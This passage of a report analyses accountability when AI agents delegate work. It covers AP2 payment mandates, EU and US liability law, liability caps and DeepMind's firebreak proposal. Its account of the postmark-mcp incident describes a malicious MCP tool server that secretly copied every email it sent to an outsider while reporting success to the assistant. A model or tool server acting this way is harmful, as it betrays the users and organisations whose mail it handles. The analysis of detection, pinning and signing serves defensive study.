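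The evidence of the user's consent is weaker if the agent's provider signs for the user, which AP2 allows as an alternative to a credential the user holds. The signature then proves only what the provider's system did, and sellers and card companies have to trust that the provider asked the user first. This matters a good deal for a consumer who uses another company's shopping agent, but less when the retailer runs its own assistant, because the provider and the principal are then the same company.

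Mandates can't show whether the agent understood the user. The agent works out the task and drafts the text, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves how it does so outside its scope. Before it can make purchases in the user's absence, the agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants. This will catch a wrong city or month, but not necessarily an omission. If the assistant drafts "400 chairs" and the buyer confirms it without thinking of the steel frames, the signed mandate becomes evidence that she approved the incomplete description. The record meant to protect her could then help put her in the moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a failure further down the chain.

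The mandates also do not show what caused the €18,000 loss. They could prove that the retailer bought transport for €5,600 and that the broker accepted the order. They would include a customs code only if the broker had put it in the checkout, and they would probably not show where the code came from. AP2 argues that checking the limits keeps the worst financial outcome "strictly bounded". That is true of the payment, but the storage charges and cancelled orders came afterwards, and no spending limit applied to them.

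The evidence also covers only the first delegation. AP2 describes passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another as possible in principle but outside the scope of the current version. If the broker's agent hired a haulier, it would pay with the broker's money under a separate mandate that nothing would link to the retailer's. The specification also leaves open how long companies must keep these records and how anyone can demand them.

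AP2's documents prove what a party authorized and accepted, but not whether the work being paid for was good. Proving that would take a separate signed attestation of the finished work, which the accountability proposal discussed later relies on.

### Partners and payments

PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported the launch in 2025, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal, Etsy and Coinbase. The first version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the final basket and the payment. Version 0.2, which has the open and closed mandates described above, came out on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. It also added purchases made in the user's absence.

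On the same day, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for standards that replace passwords. The alliance has split the work between two groups. One covers how users delegate to agents and has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The other covers payments and has chairs from Mastercard and Visa. The card networks' role in the payments group probably matters more than being listed as launch partners, since they decide what counts as evidence when a cardholder disputes a charge.

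There is less evidence of actual use. AP2's documentation includes no figures for the number of payments made, and its sample programs simulate payment companies so that developers can try them without moving money. It describes purchases that users hand over entirely to agents as something for "the near future". Merchants can also use AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for catalogues and checkouts. In UCP, the mandates are an optional extension that works only if both the business and the shopping platform have declared support.

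## Two tool-server failures of 2025

Narrow permissions can't prevent misuse of the access they allow. In September 2025, a tool server that users had authorized to send their emails was also sending copies to an outsider. Three months earlier, the software company Asana had found that its MCP server could expose one customer's data to another.

### The copied mail server

Postmark sends automated emails for other companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, a Postmark employee created the genuine MCP server that lets AI assistants use the service. Its code was public on GitHub. On 15 September 2025, somebody uploaded a copy under the same name, postmark-mcp, to npm, a registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the upload and had never put its own server on npm, so the name was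 available.

The copy worked properly until version 1.0.16, released on 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a one-line change then added a hidden recipient to every email. The other recipients could not see the extra address, and the assistant got the same report of success as before.

The security company Koi found the change when its software, which monitors packages for new behavior, flagged version 1.0.16 and its researchers read the code. They wrote to the publisher, who did not reply but deleted the package. It was gone from npm by 25 September, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. Koi claims its software caught the theft as soon as version 1.0.16 appeared, but it gives no dates, so it is unclear how long the company knew before it warned anyone.

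According to Snyk, the first version came out only two days before the malicious one. That doesn't fit Koi's account of a betrayal, in which the tool worked for months and became part of people's daily routine before it turned malicious. A program can't earn much trust in two days, however many versions it goes through, so users more likely trusted the name.

The number of victims is uncertain. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads, but that includes clean versions from the first two days and possibly repeat downloads by the same people. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of those 300 represented an organization sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls these figures a guess. Neither Koi nor Postmark has said how many emails reached the outsider.

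#### Who could have noticed

The package ran on its users' own machines, so in a sense they operated a server that a stranger had written. The broker can't look inside the data company's server, but these users could have read all of the package's code. Few people do this, since they install packages to avoid writing and studying the code themselves. The users could also have found the extra address in their own email logs.

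Postmark may have been even better placed to notice. The package sent its emails through customers' Postmark accounts, so the same outside address would have appeared in the mail of many unrelated companies. Postmark didn't say in its statement whether it looks for such patterns.

#### Who told the users

Koi published its findings and Postmark posted a warning. A public database of harmful software added the package on 26 September (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Thailand's national cybersecurity team was still publicizing it on 1 October (ThaiCERT, *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, 2025). These were public notices, so users had to come across one to be warned.

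Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their logs and consider changing any passwords or keys that had passed through email. Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from computers where it was already installed, and Koi warned that those copies were still sending emails to the outsider. Neither company mentions compensation, so the users did the cleanup at their own expense.

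### Asana's fault between customers

Asana sells software for managing team projects and tasks. It ran an MCP server that let customers query their project and task data from other companies' AI applications. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes the notice Asana sent to customers, and IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) preserves the updates from Asana's public status page. Together they show how much customers could learn at each stage of the incident.

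| Date in 2025 | What Asana did | What a customer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Released the server, apparently with the fault already in it | A new feature was available |
| 4 June | Found the fault and took the server offline | The connection had stopped working |
| 5 June | Posted a status notice | The server was "undergoing maintenance" |
| 16 June | Wrote to customers and mentioned a bug on the status page | Other MCP users might have been able to see its data |
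| 17 June | Put the server back online | It had to reconnect by hand |

The fault was live for 34 days, and Asana took another 12 to tell customers. It may have needed some of that time to work out whom to tell. But the word "maintenance" gave customers no reason to check whether their assistants had retrieved someone else's data.

Asana said the exposure involved no hacking. The fault could have exposed projects, tasks and other records to users at other companies, within the limits of the MCP user's permissions. UpGuard saw no sign that anyone had looked at another company's data. Lyons, a reporter at The Register, asked how many customers the fault had affected and got no answer. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, Asana told BleepingComputer that the number was roughly 1,000, out of more than 130,000 paying customers. The notice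 went to every customer with a user who had tried the server, so the figure probably counts companies whose data could have been exposed, whether or not anyone saw it.

Neither UpGuard nor Lyons reports how Asana's staff found the fault, and Asana's public incident report does not explain the coding error. The failure resembles Hardy's confused deputy, because the server could reach many customers' data and had to determine which data each caller was allowed to see, but this is only a guess about the cause.

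Asana was best placed to notice the leak earlier, for example by connecting two test customers and checking whether either could read the other's tasks. A customer could have noticed if its assistant had mentioned an unfamiliar project. The company whose data leaked had almost no chance of noticing, because any record of the access was on Asana's side.

Asana repaired the code and reset every connection. Customers could ask for logs of their own users' activity and, once it was ready, a report on the incident. Asana also asked them to check what they had recently obtained through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else. This made each customer responsible for deleting data it might not know it had. A model may already have worked another company's figures into a summary, where they would be hard to recognize.

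In its annual report for the year to 31 January 2026, Asana names the flaw as an example when it warns investors about security incidents. It mentions no payment to customers there, but warns that the liability limits in its contracts may not be enough to protect it from privacy and security claims.

### What difference a known operator made

The theft by postmark-mcp's unknown publisher came to light about eight days after it began, while the fault in Asana's server lasted more than four times as long, even though Asana is a well-known company. Anyone could download postmark-mcp and compare its versions, but only Asana could examine its own server. Two cases can't establish a rule, especially as one was theft and the other a mistake, but they suggest that detection depends more on whether outsiders can inspect a server than on whether its operator is well known.

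Having a known operator helped a lot after the discovery. Asana could write to affected customers, switch off the server for everyone and repair it once. Each postmark-mcp user had to respond separately.

For a time, someone who wanted to complain could easily have blamed the wrong person. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects. But the copied code still credited the genuine author at Postmark, and Snyk listed that name as the package's author. Snyk also could not tell at first whether the attack had reached Postmark's own code, because the genuine GitHub page had just disappeared.

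Postmark's users had a contract with Postmark, but Postmark hadn't written or distributed the package. Asana's customers had a contract with the company at fault, so they could ask it for logs and an explanation. The later discussion of liability covers whether either group had a legal claim to compensation.

A known operator can also limit its responsibility by contract. Under Asana's *Product-Specific Terms*, customers now use beta versions of its AI features at their own risk. These terms date from after the incident and may not cover the MCP server. Atlassian, a software company that launched its own MCP server in May 2025, tells customers that connecting an MCP client to its products is "a customer-elected action". That is fair for the choice of client, but customers don't control how well Atlassian builds its server.

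#### An outage one company further back

Asana's server failed again on 18 November 2025. According to Asana (2025), the server relied on a storage service from Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites. When that service broke down, about 100 users got errors or could not reach Asana's server over three hours. A customer that had approved Asana's server also depended on Cloudflare, much as the retailer depended on the data company.

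Asana published the cause, the times and the number of users, a fuller public account than it gave in June, and said it was working to make the server less vulnerable to such outages. An outage is also much easier to notice, because requests fail. A request can appear to succeed even when it sends a hidden copy of an email, returns another customer's task list or gives a wrong customs code.

### When a server changes after approval

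A company usually examines a tool server when it first connects to it. The version of postmark-mcp available on 16 September didn't steal emails, but an automatic update could have replaced it a day later with one that did. Asana's fault fits this pattern less well because it was apparently there from the first release, but the June repair also changed the server without customers installing anything.

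Pinning means installing one exact version of a package and refusing later ones until someone has checked them. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe. But the clean versions were on npm for only two days, so a user who first installed the package on 18 September and pinned it would have kept the malicious version. Pinning also blocks updates that fix problems.

It doesn't work at all for a remote server such as Asana's or the data company's, because the customer has no copy to keep. The version number that a server reports is a poor substitute. In the code that Snyk published from version 1.0.18, the server still reported its version to hosts as 1.0.0.

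**Signed releases.** A publisher can sign each version so that users' software can reject one that someone else has altered or uploaded. This would have done little in the Postmark case, because the same publisher released both the clean and the malicious versions and could have signed both. It would have protected only users who required Postmark's own key, and they would have found no release on npm signed with it. Signing would not have helped in Asana's case either, because customers were already dealing with the genuine company. As with a broker's signed Agent Card, the signature shows who holds the key but not whether the signed program is safe.

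A registry could require publishers to prove that they control a company's website before using the company's name, which npm did not do in this case. That would probably have stopped postmark-mcp. It would not stop a publisher who builds a reputation under their own name and later abuses it, and it would not have caught the fault in Asana's server, because Asana would have passed any identity check.

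A database of known bad versions, such as OSV's, helps companies find copies that are still on their computers, but the entry for postmark-mcp appeared only after the package was gone. A company can also keep a private registry that contains only versions its own staff have approved, though they then have to read the code themselves. Koi sells a product that does part of this work, so it has a commercial interest in describing MCP's whole model as broken.

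A host can ask a person to approve a server again after a change, but it first has to detect the change. Comparing the tool definitions would have missed this one, because the only notable difference Snyk found between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was in how the program sent an email.

A host could instead ask the user to approve every new version. A user who had installed postmark-mcp on its first day might then have received as many as 18 requests in three days. The user would have had to spot a single line in a file of more than 230 lines to refuse the right one.

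The host depends on a remote server's operator to announce a change. When Asana reset all connections, it in effect forced customers to approve the server again. But they had to decide before Asana had finished its full report, so they had little evidence beyond its word that the fault was fixed. Asana has since replaced the server with a second version. In *Asana MCP update*, Dust told users who reach Asana through its software that they would have to reconnect. This upgrade was routine, but it required much the same action as the reset after the data exposure. People who often get such requests will probably stop asking why.

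**Checking what the server did.** None of these defences involves checking what the server did. Comparing the recipients in a company's Postmark log with the ones its assistant had named would have revealed the theft at the first email. Snyk also recommends blocking the outsider's domain on the company's own network, but that may achieve little because Postmark's servers delivered the copies.

Checking is harder when there is no independent record to compare with. To check the data company's customs code, the broker would need a second source or someone who knows customs rules, at least for a sample of shipments. This would raise the cost of each job but could catch a code that was wrong from the day the broker approved the server.

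## Who is liable in Europe and North America

The retailer wants its €18,000 back. It has a contract with the broker but none with the data company, whose wrong customs code held up the chairs. It could sue the broker for breach of contract, or try to show that either the broker or the data company caused the loss through carelessness. Legislators have recently added rules for software and AI, but most of these don't cover a purely financial loss that one company causes another.

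### Defective software in the European Union

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, but the person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. As first published, it applied to products that reach the market after 9 December, while the old rules cover those that reached it before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product launched on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

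The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, add that it makes no difference whether customers install a program or use it over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. A company that builds software only for its own use is also a manufacturer, so the broker can't avoid liability on the ground that it never sold its agent. An agent that was running before December can come under the new rules later if an update or continued learning changes it substantially.

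The directive doesn't cover services, except for related services, which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. An example is the constant supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A related service counts as a component if the product's manufacturer controls its integration. The data company's lookups resemble the traffic data, because the broker's agent can't classify goods without them. But the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and the data company could argue that a wrong row in its table is only information. The traffic data seems the closer comparison, though a court may disagree.

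A manufacturer controls an integration if it connects the component itself or consents to somebody else doing so. The broker meets this test because it connected its agent to the data company's server. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by failing to forbid it. A company that sells a chat application able to connect to any MCP server would therefore probably not be liable for a server that a user adds. The answer is less clear when an agent finds its partner in an open registry, because the operator has allowed such connections in general without considering this one. An approved list is much better evidence of consent. Oddly for a safety law, a company that vets its agent's partners could therefore be liable for more of them than a company that doesn't.

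The retailer cannot claim under the European Union's directive, because only human beings have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid a person's losses can take over the claim. The directive covers only death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Storage charges and cancelled orders are pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any such damage, which the recitals expressly exclude. Even if customs officers had broken the chairs, the retailer would have no claim, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The product must also be defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a wrong customs code does not endanger anyone.

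In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, a companion law that would have made negligence claims over AI easier for companies and individuals to prove. The retailer must therefore rely on national contract and negligence law, which the product directive does not affect. Countries differ over whether a company can recover purely financial loss from a firm with which it has no contract, so the retailer's claim against the broker is safer than one against the data company.

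### If the load had injured somebody

Suppose instead that the broker's software plans how to stack the load, using pallet weights from the data company's server. Because one weight is wrong, a stack of chairs falls on a shopper in Lyon, whose lost earnings and medical costs come to €18,000.

The shopper could claim from the broker as manufacturer of the planning software, and also from the data company if its service counts as a component. They would be jointly and severally liable, so she could collect the whole sum from either. The broker couldn't reduce what it owes her by showing that the data company had also contributed to the accident, and no contract could limit what she receives. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence is not available if the defect is in software or a related service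 still under the manufacturer's control, so the broker couldn't use it if the data company had changed its table last week.

After paying, the broker could try to recover the money from the data company under national law. The ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person. If the data company's terms capped its liability to the broker at €50 and a court enforced the cap, the broker would bear €17,950. Under the directive itself, a manufacturer can't recover the money from a micro or small enterprise that supplied defective software as a component if the manufacturer waived that right in their contract.

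The directive also addresses the problem that each company keeps its own logs. If the shopper presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the broker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the broker doesn't, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the shopper shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Under the directive's recitals, this rule applies to AI systems, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how one works. The broker can still try to disprove what the court presumes.

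These rules cover evidence that a defendant holds, while national law governs disclosure by third parties. A shopper who sued only the broker might not get the data company's records. She would do better to sue both, but she would first have to learn that the data company exists.

### Free software and the failures of 2025

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing it in a public repository does not by itself count as supplying it to the market. The exemption probably protects a volunteer who publishes a small tool server, but not a company that charges for a server or takes users' personal data in exchange for it. Taking personal data probably does not rule out the exemption if the company uses it only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

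A company that builds a volunteer's free tool server into a product it sells is liable for the server's defects. An injured person can claim from the company but not from the volunteer, so using a free server carries a financial risk.

Even if the directive had applied in 2025, it would not have helped the victims of the copied mail server or of Asana's fault. Its recitals distinguish the destruction of data from leaks, and leave leaks to data-protection law. People whose personal data leaked may have had a claim for compensation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The companies that installed postmark-mcp could sue its publisher for deliberate wrongdoing, if they could find him and he could pay, but they had no obvious claim against Postmark. Asana's customers could claim under their contract with Asana, subject to its limits on liability.

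### When a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system

The AI Act, the EU's regulation on the safety of AI systems, places duties on companies and lets authorities fine them, but it doesn't give the retailer a claim for its loss. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Booking freight and classifying furniture are not in Annex III, so Article 25, which divides duties along the supply chain, doesn't apply to the chairs.

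It would apply if the retailer also used its purchasing assistant to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which sets out the text as amended in July 2026, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
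- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The retailer would fall under the last of these, even without retraining the model or writing any code. It would take on the provider's duties, including assessing whether the system complies with the Act. The company that first sold the system would no longer count as its provider, but would have to help the retailer. Under the amended text, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The seller owes none of this help if it clearly specified, which it could do in the terms of sale, that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

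Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. If the retailer's assistant checked applicants' qualifications through another company's tool server, the two companies would need such an agreement. An agent can connect to a new MCP server in seconds, but a high-risk system would have to wait until both companies had agreed to terms. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which could make agreement faster.

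Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model. A retailer that checked qualifications using a server published under such a licence would have no right under Article 25 to the operator's help.

The rule seems to fit a supplier chosen in advance better than a partner an agent finds during a job. It is also unclear how far down a supply chain the rule reaches. If the operator of the qualifications server buys its data from another firm, that firm might be supplying a service "used" in the retailer's system, or only supplying the operator. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines.

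The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Article 25 is in Section 3, so no company has to have the written agreement before 2 December 2027.

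After those dates, a breach of the AI Act could also support a claim for compensation. Under the product liability directive, courts presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's recitals mention a product that lacks the logging the law requires. A missing log, which otherwise tends to protect the company that failed to keep it, could therefore help an injured person.

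### Contracts that no person reviewed

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the resulting terms. If the companies were American, the broker therefore couldn't deny that it had a contract with the retailer just because no person at either company saw the terms before the two agents agreed on them. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, approved the act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. An electronic agent is any program that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review, so the term covers an old-fashioned web shop as well as the retailer's assistant.

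The act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their behavior. It leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law, so if the assistant had agreed to pay €60,000 instead of €6,000, section 14 would not settle whether the retailer had to pay. Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, but it wasn't written for two programs dealing with each other. The drafters had in mind software that follows preset instructions, and their commentary leaves courts to adapt the definition if programs learn to act autonomously.

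Section 14 would give the retailer a contract on which to sue the broker, and a signed mandate could help prove what the agents had agreed. But the assistant may have accepted a clause limiting the broker's liability, and under the same section the retailer could not avoid that clause merely because nobody on its staff had read it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A broker with a valid contract might still argue that its agent, not the company, made the mistake. Air Canada made a similar argument in a case about a refund.

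Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Before booking flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page stating that the reduction did not apply after travel. Moffatt applied within the 90 days. The airline admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

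In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. Press reports later presented the "separate legal entity" phrase as the airline's own claim, but it was Rivers's description of an argument that the airline had not explained.

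Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Going by the fares and taxes itemized in the decision, the damages contain two $10 errors and should have been $670.88.

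The Air Canada case was a small claim, and other courts don't have to follow it. But its reasoning applies easily to the broker, which could not blame its own agent for what the agent told the retailer. It is less clear that the broker is also liable for the data company's mistake. Air Canada had published both the right and the wrong information itself, whereas the broker could argue that it reasonably relied on a commercial supplier. A furniture importer would also find it harder than a grieving passenger to show that it was reasonable to accept the code unchecked. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced the relevant part, so a broker that did produce a clause limiting its liability might do better.

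A claimant can sometimes sue a supplier further back in the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Mobley v. Workday, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the claim was right. The supplier's software in that case had also assessed the claimant, whereas the data company knew nothing of the retailer.

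### California's rule on autonomous AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) makes a similar principle law. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill in October 2025, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, last updated on 1 January 2026, lists it as section 1714.46.

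The bill closed off a defence that had apparently never worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, found no example of a defendant succeeding with it and cited Air Canada's attempt. Under the new law, claimants must still prove everything their claim requires, such as carelessness and a link to the harm.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the ban too broadly. Companies might then be unable to present evidence about an AI system even if it was relevant to what caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable or whether someone else was at fault. The final law expressly allows evidence on all three.

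AB 316 stops companies from blaming their software but lets them show that someone else was at fault. In a chain of agents, that permission probably matters more than the ban. A California court can divide responsibility for harm according to each party's share of the fault. The broker could not argue that its model had picked the customs code by itself, but it could argue that the data company supplied a bad code or that the retailer's assistant left out the steel frames. The companies can still blame each other, so the problem of many hands remains.

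A newer case may show how much care a court expects from an AI developer. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case concerns one developer's precautions, so it may offer little guidance on how to divide a loss among companies whose agents merely worked together.

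### How liability caps divide the €18,000

The most important rule for the retailer may be a liability limit in the companies' own contracts. Suppose the broker's terms limit its liability to €6,000 per job, and the data company's terms limit its liability to €50 per claim. Suppose also that both have broken their contracts, the courts enforce both limits, and everyone can pay.

The retailer claims €18,000 from the broker but receives only €6,000, the broker's cap, so it bears €12,000. The broker claims that €6,000 from the data company, which supplied the wrong code, but receives only €50, the data company's cap, so the broker bears €5,950. In general, if the loss is L, the broker's cap is a and the data company's cap is b, with b ≤ a ≤ L, the retailer bears L − a, the broker a − b and the data company b.

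| Limits in the two contracts | Retailer bears | Broker bears | Data company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker €6,000, data company €50 | €12,000 | €5,950 | €50 |
| Broker unlimited, data company €50 | €0 | €17,950 | €50 |
| Broker €6,000, data company unlimited | €12,000 | €0 | €6,000 |
| Neither limited | €0 | €0 | €18,000 |

The retailer's share depends only on the broker's cap. If the data company agreed to unlimited liability, the retailer would still lose €12,000, because the broker could pass on only the €6,000 it had paid. So the retailer would gain little from better terms between the broker and the data company unless its own contract improved too.

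The caps also affect who has a reason to prevent the error. Suppose one lookup in 1,000 leads to a loss like this one, so the average loss is €18 per lookup. Of that, the retailer bears €12, the broker €5.95 and the data company 5 cents. If a second check cost €2 per lookup, the broker would have a financial reason to pay for it, but the data company would not, apart from protecting its reputation. If the check cost €10, it would still save more than it cost overall, but it would cost the broker more than it saved the broker. The retailer could gain by paying the broker to do the check, but only if the retailer knew about the lookup.

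A €50 cap may be fair. If the data company charges a few cents for a lookup, it can't insure every customer's customers against losses of thousands of euros at that price. Courts generally give businesses considerable freedom to agree on such limits, though many legal systems don't enforce them after deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence.

In its article *AI and accountability*, the law firm A&O Shearman asks whether companies' contracts deal with the "squeezed middle", the company caught between its suppliers' terms and its customers'. The broker is in that position, and can protect itself by lowering its liability cap towards its supplier's, at the retailer's expense. If it matched its supplier's €50 cap, the retailer would bear €17,950 of the loss.

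### Should the broker answer for everything?

A simple remedy would make the company that deals with the customer liable for the whole loss, even if one of its suppliers was at fault. The broker would then pay the retailer €18,000, and the retailer would not need to find the data company or work out which of them was at fault. The broker chose its data source and could choose a better one, or buy insurance. The EU already does something similar for the injured shopper, who can claim the full loss from the manufacturer.

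One objection is that the company at fault may pay almost nothing. If the data company keeps its €50 liability cap, the rule moves the retailer's loss to the broker but gives the data company no more reason to correct its table. This is a serious problem, but the cap causes it. A legislator could solve it by forbidding suppliers from limiting what they owe the company that had to pay for the loss, though this would make lookups more expensive.

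The broker may also be unable to bear the loss. If it earns €300 on a booking, it needs 60 bookings to make up for one wrong code. A large logistics company can spread such losses over many jobs, so the rule might push small brokers out of the market or lead them to refuse work that involves customs. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability for whoever deploys an agent would become an obstacle to using agents unless companies had new infrastructure to manage and insure the risk. They designed such infrastructure, so they have an interest in the conclusion, and their introduction gives no insurance figures to support it. Brokers and contractors, however, have long been responsible for subcontractors they can't fully monitor. Blycha and colleagues' argument is stronger for partners that an agent finds at run time, because an insurer would know little about the risk it was covering.

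It may also be wrong to place every duty on one company when several could have prevented the harm. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties along the supply chain according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. The paper is about the AI Act, but its principles also give a sensible way to split liability for the chairs. The data company controlled its table, the broker could have foreseen that some codes would be wrong, and both earned money from the lookup. But a court would need records from both companies to apply these principles, and the retailer would have to wait and pay for the legal dispute. The retailer could avoid this if the broker had to pay first and then recover the data company's share. The next section describes a proposal for liability firebreaks, which would set the points in a chain where one party has to take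 responsibility.

The rule is also less simple than it sounds, because every company in a chain has a customer. For the shoppers in Lyon whose orders fell through, the company facing the customer is the retailer. If they were entitled to compensation, the retailer would have to pay them in full and then claim from the broker, which would claim from the data company. Who bore the loss in the end would again depend on whether the caps let each company pass it back.

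Finally, the retailer contributed to its own loss by not mentioning the steel frames. If the broker had to pay the full €18,000, the retailer would have less reason to describe its goods properly next time. Even the EU's product directive allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. It would be fair to do the same here, but only to the extent that a better description would have changed the code. Nobody can tell whether mentioning steel would have changed it without knowing how the data company's server arrived at its answer.

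## A proposal for accountability along the chain

The retailer can claim from the broker and the broker from the data company, but both claims depend on contract terms that no person reviewed and logs that nobody had to keep. In February 2026, Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that when one agent hands work to another, the two sides agree in advance on what counts as finished, who checks it and who bears the loss if it fails.

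The DeepMind paper proposes a design but reports no experiments. *AIP* (2026), which presents a working token system for MCP and A2A, notes that the paper included no protocol or implementation. Others have since built parts of something similar, but the whole design remains untested at scale.

### Checking through the broker

The retailer has no contract with the data company, so the data company isn't obliged to report to it. The broker may also want to hide its supplier's name from its customer. Even if all the companies were willing to share, their monitoring tools might not work together.

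Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the broker to check the data company's work. The broker's agent monitors the work and sends the retailer a signed summary of it along with its own status update. Their sample summary lists a finished sub-task, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. The retailer then judges how well the broker checks its suppliers, perhaps with the help of a third party that certifies the broker's methods. If the data company used a supplier of its own, it would check that supplier in the same way, so each company would judge only its direct suppliers.

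At the end of the job, the broker hands over its result with all the attestations it has collected. The retailer checks the broker's work, then uses the attestations to see whether the broker checked the data company's work.

The proposal is unclear about who signs. In one passage the broker signs a report on its supplier, and in another the supplier signs and the broker passes the statement on. The data company's signature would prove only that the company claimed its code was right, and the broker's only that the broker claimed to have checked. However precise a score of 0.87 looks, it is only as reliable as the method used to calculate it.

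Trust doesn't automatically pass along a chain of signatures either. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for agents, discusses a narrower kind of attestation, in which a chip certifies which program it is running. Even there, if the first machine verified the second and the second verified the third, whether a user can trust the third depends on what each attestation means and whether the second had authority to vouch for others. The survey calls this an open problem.

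Still, a signed report would help the retailer, because a broker that had signed a false statement about checking the code would be much easier to sue than one that kept no log.

### Liability firebreaks

Under the proposal, liability follows the contracts. The retailer claims from the broker, which can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor, and the broker then claims from the data company. Tomašev and colleagues add that the first party cannot hold the third liable. That is too strong as a statement of law, because an injured shopper in the EU may be able to claim directly from a component's manufacturer. Liability caps can also prevent the full loss from being passed on to the company at fault.

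Long chains add another problem, because nobody can reasonably expect the buyer to audit a subcontractor five hand-overs away. To address this, Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, which are points fixed by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

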